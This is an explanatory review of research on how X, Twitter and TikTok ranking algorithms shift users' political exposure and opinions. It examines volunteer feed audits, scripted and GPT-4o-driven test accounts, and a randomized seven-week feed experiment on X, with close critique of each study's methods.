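They then compared this order with each participant's values, using a rank correlation. A score of 1 means two lists have the same order, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means no relation. The posts available from followed accounts scored 0.302 against users' values, with no difference between the parties, so people mostly follow accounts that share their values. The values that ranking promoted scored −0.150. The table shows how the parties differed, and how each group's likes, reposts and replies compared with its values.

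| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that ranking promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values that ranking promoted, repeat study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The conflict between the ranking and Democrats' values is weak to moderate, and it held up when the researchers repeated the study. For Republicans, the figure is close to zero and changed sign, so the safest conclusion is that ranking neither matched nor opposed their values. In an article that the South African site Stuff reprinted, three of the researchers wrote that the promoted content was "more than four times more misaligned" for Democrats, but that ratio means little because the Republican figure might be zero.

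Epstein and colleagues propose that replies explain the gap. People like and repost what they agree with but sometimes reply to argue, and X's published weights counted a predicted reply far more than a predicted like. If Democrats argue more, the software may learn to show them more posts to argue with. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further, stating that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Epstein and colleagues found the opposite for likes and reposts, which make up most engagement.

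The evidence for the reply explanation is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only 6.8% of these, or about 65, were replies. They say nobody has yet tested the feedback loop causally. A simpler explanation also fits their data. Posts that were popular across X as a whole in 2024 fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', so software that promoted popular posts to everyone would produce a similar gap, even if Democrats never replied to anything. The method can't easily separate the two explanations, because it seems to compare every participant with one common list of promoted values rather than a list for that person's own feed.

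Another result from the French audit also fits poorly with the reply theory. Among posts that had received replies, Twitter showed the one-twelfth with the most replies per view 97% less often than their share of published posts would predict. This could be an artefact, since a post that the software hides gets few views, so a couple of replies from friends give it a high rate.

### X's answer

X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded in a post on 18 August 2026, the day after the paper came out. Bier wrote, "This is no longer true," but conceded much of the diagnosis. Bier said that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke anger, and that the company had known that angry replies led people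 to see more of it. In July, according to Bier, X gave the reply prediction a 15-fold boost when the post came from a friend, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude.

Bier had announced a related change on 13 July, while still head of product. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) describes it as a boost for posts between users who follow each other. *Twitter Thoughts For You*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that followed accounts supplied 37% of the first 300 items in a single user's feed after the change, up from 27%.

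That supports the claim that friends became more visible, but not the claim about ragebait, for which Bier gave no data or definition. It also doesn't show how the parties' exposure changed. Politicians rarely follow their readers back, so a boost for mutual follows probably reduces exposure for all of them, and it might reduce one party's more than the other's. Epstein and colleagues' figures describe the ranking in autumn 2024, and someone would have to record feeds again to see whether the gap between Democrats and Republicans has closed.

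### Why the studies disagree about opponents

The French audit found that ranking favoured the user's own side, at least on the left, while the American one found a larger rise in posts from opponents. Posts from accounts the user didn't follow explain most of this contradiction. The French percentages exclude them, but they made up 43% of the algorithmic feed in the American study.

A hypothetical left-wing user follows accounts whose posts are 8% right-wing. Ranking cuts that share by 31%, as it did for the French centre-left, to 5.5%. But 37% of the ranked feed comes from accounts the user doesn't follow. If a quarter of those posts are right-wing, the whole feed is about 13% right-wing (0.63 × 5.5% + 0.37 × 25%). An auditor who counted only posts from followed accounts would correctly report that ranking showed this user a smaller share of right-wing posts, and one who counted the whole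 feed would correctly report a larger share.

Bouchaud and colleagues also labelled accounts, so a left-wing activist's holiday photo counts as a left-wing post, whereas Milli and colleagues had readers label each post and counted only political ones. France's several parties allow a category such as "further right than me", while the American survey sorted people into two sides. The studies took place within weeks of each other, so a change in the software is less likely to explain their different results, although the American recordings overlapped with the alleged boost for Musk.

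Epstein and colleagues measured whether posts conflicted with users' values. A post that conflicts with a Democrat's values can come from another Democrat, such as a senator who promotes the value of security by calling for tighter borders. Like the French audit, the study also excluded posts from strangers. For both reasons, it can't confirm that ranking shows Democrats more posts from their opponents, although people often cite it as evidence of this.

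Another doubt concerns the pool of available posts, which the researchers took from the "Following" tab. Grabowicz (2025) reports in *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* that X was ranking that tab too, favoring recent posts. If X already did so in autumn 2024, its software had partly selected the pool before the comparison began.

### Who volunteers

All three studies relied on people willing to install a program that reads their feed. These people probably trust universities more than the average user, and in the United States and France that trust may be more common on the left. The 2023 American pool had 618 left-leaning users and 188 right-leaning ones. Among the participants Milli and colleagues recruited, 56% were Democrats and 53% were under 35, compared with 43% and 33% in a 2020 national survey of Twitter users.

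Reporting each side separately, as both 2023 studies did, keeps the larger group from dominating the results but leaves the smaller group's figures imprecise. Quotas can balance the sample between parties, but the Republicans who install a researcher's extension may still not be typical of Republicans on X.

Browser extensions record feeds only on computers, so they miss what people see in the phone app. Bouchaud and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for Twitter users in general, but argue that even a partial audit is worth doing because a platform ought to treat people acceptably on every device. This argument is good when an audit finds a problem, but weaker when it finds none, because the phone app could still have one.

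## Test accounts run by scripts and by AI agents

Researchers can avoid depending on volunteers by creating their own accounts and choosing each account's politics. Several such audits of Twitter/X and TikTok around US elections found a lean to the right. These audits measure what a platform shows to a particular kind of new account, which may differ a good deal from what it shows to long-time users.

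### From a blank account to a comparison

The auditor creates accounts and gives each a political profile. A script may make an account follow politicians or watch partisan videos, or a language model may react to posts as a person with certain views might. The auditor then records what the platform shows each account and compares the results.

What an audit measures depends on which feeds it compares. Comparing an account's algorithmic feed with its chronological one shows what the algorithmic feed adds. Comparing accounts with opposite politics shows whether the platform treats both sides alike. If two accounts behave identically but declare different ages, any lasting difference between their feeds shows that the platform responds to age.

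A platform may not detect the political leaning a test account is meant to have, so some auditors check whether it has. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers trained 25 accounts, then examined each one's recommendations to see whether TikTok had learned its intended leaning. TikTok plays a video as soon as it loads, and watching a video can change later recommendations, so the researchers had to collect about 60 recommendations per account without triggering a "watch".

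Results from test accounts don't describe typical users, because the auditor decides how many accounts lean each way and what they do. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* mentions the common objection that ranking software reflects what earlier users responded to. An audit that leaves out user behaviour therefore can't show that the software adds anything to users' own preferences. Some researchers try to answer this objection by pairing a bot that behaves like a real user with one that only follows recommendations.

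### Accounts that only follow

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, set up 20 test accounts before the 2022 US midterm elections. Each started by following one candidate in a close Senate race, a Democrat for half the accounts and a Republican for the other half. Twice a day, each test account followed six more accounts. Half of the test accounts chose from people their existing contacts had retweeted, and the other half from Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions. The test accounts never liked or posted anything. Many real users rarely post either, since the less active three quarters of American Twitter users post a median of zero times a month.

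Twitter restricted two of the accounts, which left 18. By November, five followed mostly left-leaning accounts, five followed mostly right-leaning ones, and eight had mixed networks. From 2 to 25 November, a script recorded the first 50 posts of each account's algorithmic and chronological feeds twice a day.

The team scored authors from −1 (left) to 1 (right) by whom they retweeted. On that scale, the algorithmic feed was 0.12 further right than the chronological one. Replacing three left-wing authors with right-wing ones in a feed of 50 posts would have the same effect. The difference between accounts with left-leaning and right-leaning networks was 1.54, about 13 times as large.

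For accounts with left-leaning networks, the algorithmic feed reduced the share of election posts from 30.5% to 24.9%. Authors who stay out of politics score 0, so a left-wing account's feed appears to move right when it shows more football and less politics. The chronological feeds of these accounts had also been further left than the networks they followed, so ranking partly corrected an imbalance. For accounts with mixed or right-leaning networks, ranking moved the feed away from the political centre.

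Politicians' posts made up 2.9% of the chronological feed and 5.4% of the algorithmic one, with the largest increase for accounts with right-leaning networks. Those accounts also saw at least one post about a false or unsupported election rumour in 28% of sessions on the algorithmic feed, compared with 14% on the chronological feed. But they saw links to unreliable websites in only 27% of algorithmic sessions, compared with 93% of chronological ones, because the algorithmic feed contained far fewer links of any kind. An auditor who counted only links would have concluded that ranking reduced these accounts' exposure to misinformation.

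The team's 1,728 recordings make the estimates fairly precise for these 18 accounts, but five left-leaning networks can't represent all the networks that left-leaning people might build. Duskin and colleagues present their results as a baseline from before the major changes at Twitter. Elon Musk had taken over days before the recording began, so the software was probably still close to what the company had built before him.

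Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 test accounts on X during the 2024 presidential election and looked at out-of-network posts. Right-leaning accounts benefited most from exposure through these posts, according to the summary in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*. The test accounts could follow only media outlets and political figures, which gave them clear but unusual profiles, without friends or other interests such as football clubs. Some followed nobody, and Duskin and colleagues report that X's recommendations to these accounts leaned right too.

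If an account follows nobody, past suggestions can't have shaped its network, but it also has no chronological feed to serve as a baseline. Right-wing posts may have been the most popular on X that autumn, and software with no data about a user may well default to popular posts.

### Opposite accounts on TikTok

TikTok's "For You" feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so auditors there usually compare accounts with opposite politics. The largest such audit of the 2024 US presidential race is *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026).

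For *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, researchers set up 21 phones every week from 30 April 2024, each with a new account for an invented person aged 22 to 24. They made the phones appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Eighteen accounts each spent a day watching up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, while the other three watched none. All 21 then watched whatever TikTok recommended for six days. TikTok's bot detection stopped some runs, and the Texas phones lost their connection for weeks in the summer while nobody was available to fix them. Only 323 of 567 runs were usable.

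These runs produced about 284,000 recommendations. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than those trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side.

Nearly all of the second gap came from videos attacking the account's own party. Democratic accounts received anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts received anti-Republican ones 5.8% of the time. Videos praising the other party were rare for both, at 2.9% and 2.3%. In total, Democratic accounts received roughly twice as much opposing content as Republican accounts, so the reported 7.5% appears to be a difference in percentage points.

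The labels may exaggerate how much of the opposing content came from Republicans. The team counted every anti-Democratic video as Republican-aligned, which would include a left-wing activist condemning President Biden over the war in Gaza. Foreign policy was one of the topics, along with immigration and crime, that drove the Democratic accounts' exposure to opposing content, so some of that content may have been criticism from the left.

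Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether popularity could explain the imbalance. They built 48 models of a feed that recommends videos purely by visible measures such as likes, comments and follower counts, and the real feed leaned further towards Republicans than any of them predicted. In an earlier version, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), they also calculated that a hidden measure of engagement could explain the imbalance only if its gap between the parties' videos were 98 times the gap in likes. This doesn't rule out a hidden measure, because 98 times a small gap may not be very large and TikTok has engagement data that outsiders can't see.

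The training videos are a more serious problem. The researchers matched Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes, but eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones tended to belong to independent creators. TikTok's software may have classified accounts trained on the Democratic videos as followers of official news, and those trained on the Republican videos as fans of political commentary. Fans of commentary might get more partisan videos whichever party they support. The researchers acknowledge the difference between the channels, and their data can't rule out this explanation.

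The researchers also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in content from their own side. The survey adds little evidence, because the sample was unrepresentative and the question covered the 12 months from March 2024. That period included Donald Trump's election victory and return to office, which would have increased the number of pro-Trump videos on almost any platform.

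The same team also used test accounts in a 2023 audit of YouTube and found that the platform's political recommendations in the United States leaned left, so the method does not always find a lean to the right.

### AI agents on X

A script that watches every video to the end is easy to control, but few people behave that way. Alessandro Morosini, Sarah Cen and colleagues instead had a language model make the accounts' decisions for *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They planned to run 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from 5 November 2024, the day of the US election. Many accounts failed verification at sign-up, so only 826 ran, for about 13 days on average. Those accounts recorded more than 200,000 exposures, meaning appearances of a post in an account's feed.

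Every account belonged to one of 14 invented personas. The team drew their ages, education and other traits from distributions based largely on US Census data, and their politics from the Pew Research Center's nine types of voter. Eight personas leaned left and six leaned right. One was a Black woman in her twenties in Tennessee with a bachelor's degree, liberal but unenthusiastic about the Democratic Party.

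GPT-4o received a description of the persona and one post at a time, and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Before the experiment, it had also picked accounts from X's suggestions for the persona to follow. Each account was scheduled for eight sessions a day of about ten minutes each, four on "For You" and four on "Following".

### Changing one visible trait

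With real users, an auditor can't easily tell whether a platform responds to who people are or to what they do. If older users see more right-leaning posts, X may be reacting to their age, or they may click on different things. Morosini and colleagues separate the two by changing what X can see about an account while keeping its behaviour the same. They define the effect of a trait as

Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

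Y is the outcome, such as the share of right-leaning posts, and E means its average. The visible trait takes the values s₀ and s₁, for example two dates of birth. The rule π turns each post into a reaction, and here it is GPT-4o with the persona's description. Because π is the same in both terms, it can't cause the difference. A comparison of real younger and older users would have π₀ in one term and π₁ in the other, so it would mix the platform's response to age with its response to behaviour.

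The plan gave each persona 80 accounts in four equal groups. The first group kept the persona's own traits, the second connected through an internet address in a different place, the third declared a different age, and the fourth used a display name suggesting another gender. In the third group, the accounts for the woman from Tennessee declared an age over 65, while GPT-4o kept reacting as someone in her twenties. If X showed the young version 16% right-leaning posts and the old version 19%, Δ would be three percentage points.

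The outcome tested was the extra share of a type of post in "For You" compared with "Following". Averaged across personas, none of the three traits had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Within personas, 26 of 252 effects were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance. X therefore seems to respond to these traits, but in different directions for different kinds of user. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. They also can't verify that X infers gender from a display name, so the lack of a general gender effect may only mean that X did not detect the change.

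### More from the right for both camps

The team also calculated amplification by dividing each type of post's share of "For You" by its share of "Following". An asterisk marks results too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Type of post | Share of "Following", all accounts | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
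| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

The algorithmic feed amplified right-leaning posts by a similar amount for left- and right-leaning accounts, and reduced left-leaning posts by 17% for right-leaning accounts. Left-leaning posts did not rise for left-leaning accounts, as they would have if X had simply given everyone more of their own side. In the recordings from real users in February 2023, ranking also showed left-leaning people more posts from the right.

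The changes look larger as percentages than as numbers of posts. Across all accounts, right-leaning posts rose from 14.9% of the feed to about 18.4%, or three to four more posts per hundred. Left-leaning posts started from a much lower share. If they made up 6.5% of right-leaning accounts' feeds at baseline, as they did for the other accounts, a 17% fall would remove about one post per hundred.

The baseline is odd because most personas leaned left, yet their "Following" feeds contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones. The personas followed accounts that X suggested, and if those suggestions tilted right, the baseline would hide part of the right's advantage. The labelling rules may also have contributed, since they counted a post as left- or right-leaning only if it took a clear position, and one side may do so more openly than the other. X may also have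 been ranking the "Following" tab by then.

### How the agents' behaviour affects the results

The agents did not behave much like people. The researchers told GPT-4o to react to at least one post in five, but it reacted to 63% of them, nearly always by opening the replies. It liked 5.8% of posts and followed 13 authors in 243,259 decisions. Someone who uses X for a month would normally follow new accounts, which would change both feeds.

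Opening replies could bias the political results. GPT-4o's instructions described this as something to do out of curiosity about other people's reactions, so a left-leaning agent might open the replies under a right-wing post it disagreed with. X could treat that as interest and show the agent more right-wing posts. This should have little effect on the trait comparison, because every group has the same habit, but it could affect the amplification figures, since agents with different habits might have trained "For You" differently.

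Results from each account's first day make this explanation less likely. Amplification was already 30% for right-leaning posts and −22% for left-leaning ones. After a week, the figures had shrunk to 24% and −6%, and they changed little after that. The lean was strongest when X had the least data on the agents, which suggests that it came mostly from what X shows new accounts by default. This also fits what Ye, Luceri and Ferrara found for accounts that followed nobody.

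That makes the results more relevant to someone who has just joined X than to someone who joined in 2012. The figures held steady after the first week, so the lean doesn't disappear as soon as X has some activity to learn from, but an account a few weeks old can't show what happens after years of use. The TikTok accounts each existed for only a week.

The small number of personas is another weakness. The study ran hundreds of accounts, but every right-leaning one used one of just six descriptions. Three of those six belonged to the same Pew type, the "Ambivalent Right", whose members are more likely to feel cold than warm towards Trump. Running more accounts with the same personas would not show how X treats other conservatives. Morosini and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole personas when they calculate uncertainty, but with only six to draw from, the ranges may still be too narrow.

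### Errors in the labels

The larger audits collect hundreds of thousands of posts or videos, too many for a team to review, so they rely on software to label them. Morosini and colleagues used a language model and checked its labels against those of 200 posts they had labelled by hand, but they give no accuracy figure.

Errors that are equally common in both feeds usually make amplification look smaller. Suppose right-leaning posts actually make up 10% of the chronological feed and 13% of the algorithmic one, an amplification of 30%. If the model mislabels 5% of the other posts as right-leaning, the auditor will measure 14.5% and 17.35%, and amplification will appear to be 20%. Errors that differ between the feeds are a bigger problem. If the algorithmic feed contains more sarcasm and the model misreads left-wing sarcasm as sincere, the auditor will measure a gain for the right that did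 not happen.

The TikTok audit could label only videos with English transcripts, which were 23% of the distinct videos. The researchers found a similar partisan mix in a sample of the others, but their labels still missed messages conveyed through images or tone of voice. They used votes from three language models to label each video's stance. In a study of TikTok and German elections, Tjaden and colleagues used a simpler method, assigning a video to a party if its description contained that party's hashtag. Ibrahim and colleagues say this would fail in the United States because "#trump" is among the hashtags that Democratic-aligned channels use most.

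### Short-lived results

Platforms try to remove automated accounts, which can unintentionally end an audit. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to keep recording until after the presidential inauguration in January 2025, but TikTok tightened its bot detection after 11 November. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the imbalance was specific to the campaign.

The audits are also published long after their data are collected. Duskin and colleagues published in 2026 on a feed they had recorded in 2022. The AI-agent audit's figures describe X in November 2024, in the weeks after a Republican victory, when right-leaning posts may have been unusually popular. By the time the audit came out in the summer of 2026, X was using a newer ranking system. Rerunning the same personas on today's X, outside an election season, would show how much of the lean remains.

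## Assigning people to a feed: the 2023 experiment on X

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid American X users to spend seven weeks on either the chronological or the algorithmic feed, chosen at random, and then surveyed them. This design could measure how using a feed for weeks changes people's opinions, which test accounts and recordings of volunteers' feeds can't do. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one ended up with more conservative views on several current issues than those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no such effect.

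The researchers think the algorithmic feed leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they keep seeing after leaving that feed. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the shift in opinion.

### Two experiments in one

The team could run the experiment without X's help because any user in 2023 could choose between the two feeds. The polling company YouGov recruited people who used X at least several times a month. Of the 6,043 who completed the first survey in July, 4,965 completed the second in late August or September. They were about 50 years old on average, and 46% were Democrats, 32% independents and 21% Republicans.

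At the start, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% were using the chronological one. Feeds were assigned at random, regardless of prior use, so about half of each group had to switch.

| | Drew the chronological feed | Drew the algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Began on the chronological feed | 626 | 580 |
| Began on the algorithmic feed | 1,918 | 1,841 |

Comparing the two groups in the top row gives the effect of switching the algorithm on, and comparing the two in the bottom row gives the effect of switching it off. Within each row, people were assigned to groups at random. The people in the top row had chosen an unusual setting, so they may differ from those in the bottom row in ways that nobody measured.

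### Assignment and compliance

Participants earned $2.50 for staying on their assigned feed and returning for the second survey. Afterwards, 85% said they had stayed on it always or most of the time. Some also installed a browser extension that let the researchers check which feed they were using, and 89% of this group were on the feed they had been assigned.

Gauthier and colleagues compared people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it, which gives an intention-to-treat estimate. Excluding people who didn't use their assigned feed could create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose the algorithmic feed changes nobody's mind but annoys some liberals so much that they go back to the chronological one. Dropping them would leave the algorithmic group more conservative than the other, and the researchers would mistake this difference for persuasion.

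However, an intention-to-treat estimate usually understates the effect on people who used their assigned feed. If 85% complied in every group and everyone else used the opposite feed, random assignment changed the feed of about 70% of participants (85% minus 15%). The effect on those people would then be about 1.4 times the intention-to-treat estimate. The researchers also corrected for noncompliance in a similar way and found the same pattern of results.

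People who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than those who did not (22.7% versus 20.9%). If the dropouts were mostly liberals who disliked the algorithmic feed, their absence would also look like a conservative shift. The researchers recalculated the effects under pessimistic assumptions about who had left and concluded that dropout did not account for the results.

### What the algorithmic feed showed

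The browser extension saved the first 100 posts that a participant would see on each feed. It ran for 784 people at the start and 599 at the end, and collected about 268,500 posts per feed. The language model Llama 3 labelled the posts by political leaning and type of account.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +2.9 |
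| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +1.0 |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | −15.5 |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +5.9 |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% | +2.8 |
| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% | +3.1 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +9.1 |

The last column compares the two feeds of the same person, so it does not always match the gap between the averages.

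Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones on both feeds, as one would expect with twice as many Democrats as Republicans in the sample. Ranking amplified conservative posts by about 20% and liberal posts by 3%. It also raised the conservative share of political posts for both groups of users, from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents.

The algorithmic feed differed from the chronological one much more in its amount of news than in its political balance. Posts from news organisations fell by more than half, while activists and entertainers filled more of the feed. The average post on the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 on the chronological one, so the algorithm may have demoted news simply because most news posts attract few reactions.

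### Opinions on issues moved but party loyalties did not

The table gives the average answers in all four groups. The first row is a score for how much people prioritized issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
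| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has a negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on raised the three figures by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points. Each participant's score for priorities rises in steps of a third, so a 4.7-point increase is equivalent to about one person in seven moving up a step and nobody else changing.

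The team also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. People who switched to the algorithmic feed scored 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological one. That would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The shift is modest, but seven weeks is short and most of these people already followed politics.

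Switching the algorithm off moved the index 0.02 SD in the conservative direction. A rough calculation from the reported P value rules out a liberal shift of more than about 0.03 SD. The result is therefore good evidence that leaving the algorithmic feed for seven weeks had little effect on people's views, not just a failure to detect an effect.

Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization, which the researchers combined into a single measure. The University of St.Gallen, where one of them works, suggests that opinions on current issues change more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

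Most of the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably. Hardly any Democrats considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, so the survey was unlikely to detect a small change among them on that question. Still, exposure alone does not easily explain the result, because conservative posts increased more in Democrats' feeds than in anyone else's. The researchers suggest that conservative messages more easily persuade people who are already open to them.

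### Testing the difference between the two switches

A significant effect in one direction and no significant effect in the other do not prove that the two effects differ, so researchers have to test the difference itself. The group that switched to the algorithmic feed was small, and its result could be high by chance.

Gauthier and colleagues describe two such tests and report the results only in their supplement. One checks whether switching off has an equal and opposite effect to switching on, as it would if opinions simply followed the feed. The published estimates allow a rough version of this test. Equal and opposite effects would add up to zero, but the estimates for the index add up to 0.141 SD (0.124 + 0.017), with a standard error of about 0.049. If the true effects were equal and opposite, a sum this far from zero would occur by chance about four times in a thousand, so the asymmetry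 in overall attitudes is probably real.

The difference between switching on and switching off is less clear for single questions. The same calculation gives a P value of about 0.1 for the Trump investigations. Engagement with X rose by 0.14 SD after switching on and fell by 0.06 SD after switching off, but the P value is about 0.2, so the two effects may well be equal in size and opposite in direction.

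The other test compares newcomers after seven weeks on the algorithmic feed with people who had used it all along. The averages in the table suggest that the newcomers caught up. On Zelensky, for example, they moved from 33.4% to 40.9%, close to the long-standing users' 41.0%. This is consistent with an effect that happens fairly quickly and then stops growing.

### How follows could make the effect last

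The researchers' explanation is that the algorithmic feed shows people posts by activists they don't follow, and some people start following those activists. The activists' posts then appear on both feeds, so returning to the chronological feed does not remove them.

To check the second step, the team looked up whom 2,387 participants followed after the experiment. Only 556 of these had begun on the chronological feed. Among them, those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed more conservative accounts (by 0.17 SD) and more conservative activists (by 0.18 SD) than those who stayed. They did not follow more liberal accounts. (The paper describes one of these results as a rise from 8.0% to 11.7% in the likelihood of following "any conservative account". Its margin of error is too narrow for a yes-or-no measure in so few people, and another chart labels the measure as a share, so the figures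 are probably the average share of followed accounts that were conservative.)

For the third step, the researchers compared the two groups' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. These feeds contain only posts from followed accounts, so a difference between the groups must come from whom they follow. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one. The groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

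People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the mix of accounts they followed. Their feeds then had more posts from news organisations and fewer from liberal activists, but conservative content did not change significantly.

This evidence also counts against the idea that people's views shifted because they saw less news. Switching the algorithmic feed on reduced the number of posts from liberal news outlets, and switching it off brought the news back, but opinions stayed where they were. If a lack of news had caused the shift, we would expect its return to undo at least some of it.

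### Gaps in the explanation

No participant in the experiment switched to the algorithmic feed and then back to the chronological one. Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, nevertheless wrote that the new follows "endured even after switching back to the chronological feed", and the paper's abstract gives the same impression. One group switched to the algorithmic feed and followed new accounts. A different group, which had used the algorithmic feed for an unknown time, switched to the chronological feed and kept the accounts it followed. It is reasonable to expect that the first group would also keep its follows after switching back, since most people rarely unfollow anyone, but the experiment did not test this. A direct test would put people on the algorithmic feed for seven weeks, move half of them back to the chronological feed, and survey everyone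 again a few weeks later.

The exposure figures don't fully explain the follows either. Ranking increased the share of posts from liberal activists by 3.1 percentage points and from conservative activists by 2.8, yet people followed more conservative activists but not more liberal ones. The relative increase was larger for conservative activists, at about a third compared with a quarter for liberal ones. The rest of the difference must come from the activists or their audience, and perhaps the conservative activists were better at winning followers.

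The estimated effect through follows is also surprisingly large. At 9.0 percentage points, it is three times the direct effect of ranking on conservative posts. The true figure could easily be much closer to the direct effect, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points. If the 599 people who ran the extension at the end were split like the full sample, only about 145 of them had begun on the chronological feed.

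The result is also puzzling because Twitter had offered a ranked feed since 2016, and many of the people who began the experiment on the chronological feed had probably used the ranked one before. If exposure has lasting effects, some of the shift should already have happened to them, and seven more weeks should have had less effect. One possible explanation is that they left the ranked feed early, and another is that the earlier ranking promoted different accounts. The researchers speak of "initial exposure", but they may have measured something closer to the effect of returning to a ranked feed.

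Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that the team had expected the algorithm to affect attitudes but not that the effects would be "so clearly one-directional". The team may therefore have developed the explanation based on lasting follows after seeing the results, which is another reason to test it in a dedicated experiment.

### Squaring the result with Meta's

Meta's chronological-feed experiment moved people off the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram and found no effect on their attitudes. Many readers took this as evidence that ranking does not influence political views. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the experiment tested only one of the two possible switches, from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one, and that this switch had no effect on X either. If ranking influences views by changing whom people follow, it had already changed whom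 Meta's users followed by 2020, and three months on a chronological feed would not reverse that.

The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other, whether or not the explanation based on follows is right. In both, changing the feed did not change affective polarization. But a measure of polarization can miss a shift that both parties make in the same direction. If Democrats and Republicans moved the same small distance to the right on immigration, the gap between them would not change.

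But nobody has tested switching the algorithm on for Facebook users, so we can only guess whether it would have changed anyone's views. Facebook users mostly connect with friends and relatives they already know, whereas X users mostly follow strangers, so ranking has less room to reshape people's networks on Facebook. Facebook's ranking might also have promoted a different mix of political content.

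Gauthier and colleagues find further support in experiments that paid people to leave Facebook. Quitting also removes the posts of followed accounts, so their theory predicts a larger effect than changing the feed. In 2018, quitting did reduce political polarization. But people who quit also lose the news, the arguments and the habit of checking the app, so such experiments can't isolate the effect of the accounts they followed.

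Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, offers a different reason for the mixed results of experiments on short-term effects: ranking also changes what people post. Both groups on X, like those in Meta's experiment, read posts from the same supply, so comparing the groups doesn't measure this effect.

### How far to trust the shift in opinion

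The findings about switching the algorithm on come from 1,206 people. The researchers did not formally calculate how many participants they needed and recruited as many as their budget allowed. The P values for the priorities, the Trump investigations and the follows of conservative accounts all lie between 0.02 and 0.03, and the one for Zelensky is 0.009. Results this close to the usual threshold of 0.05 are fragile. Even if the true effect on the Trump question is 5.5 points, an identical experiment would produce a significant result only about six times in ten. The index result is more convincing, with a P value of 0.004, and using an index also addresses the concern that, among many questions, some will show an effect by chance.

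The separate results support each other less than they appear to, because they all compare the switchers with the same 626 people, who stayed on the chronological feed. That group's averages stand apart, while the other three groups look much alike. A real and lasting effect would produce this pattern, but so would a random assignment that happened to put slightly more liberal people in that one group. The first survey did not ask about policy priorities, Trump or Ukraine, so the researchers can't show that the groups started out level on those questions. It did ask about party loyalties, which were balanced, and adjusting for them and other traits barely changed the estimates. A large imbalance is therefore unlikely, though a small one could have inflated the effect.

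Unmeasured traits could explain the asymmetry, though they don't undermine the estimated effect of switching the algorithm on. Someone who seeks out the chronological setting may want more control over what they read, and may react differently to the same posts. When the researchers reweighted participants so that the two starting groups matched in age, education and similar traits, the asymmetry remained. They also found no sign that people whose backgrounds made them likely to choose the chronological feed responded more strongly. They acknowledge that neither check accounts for personality. Switching the algorithm on might have had no effect on typical users even when they were new to the feed, in which case the explanation based on follows would be unnecessary.

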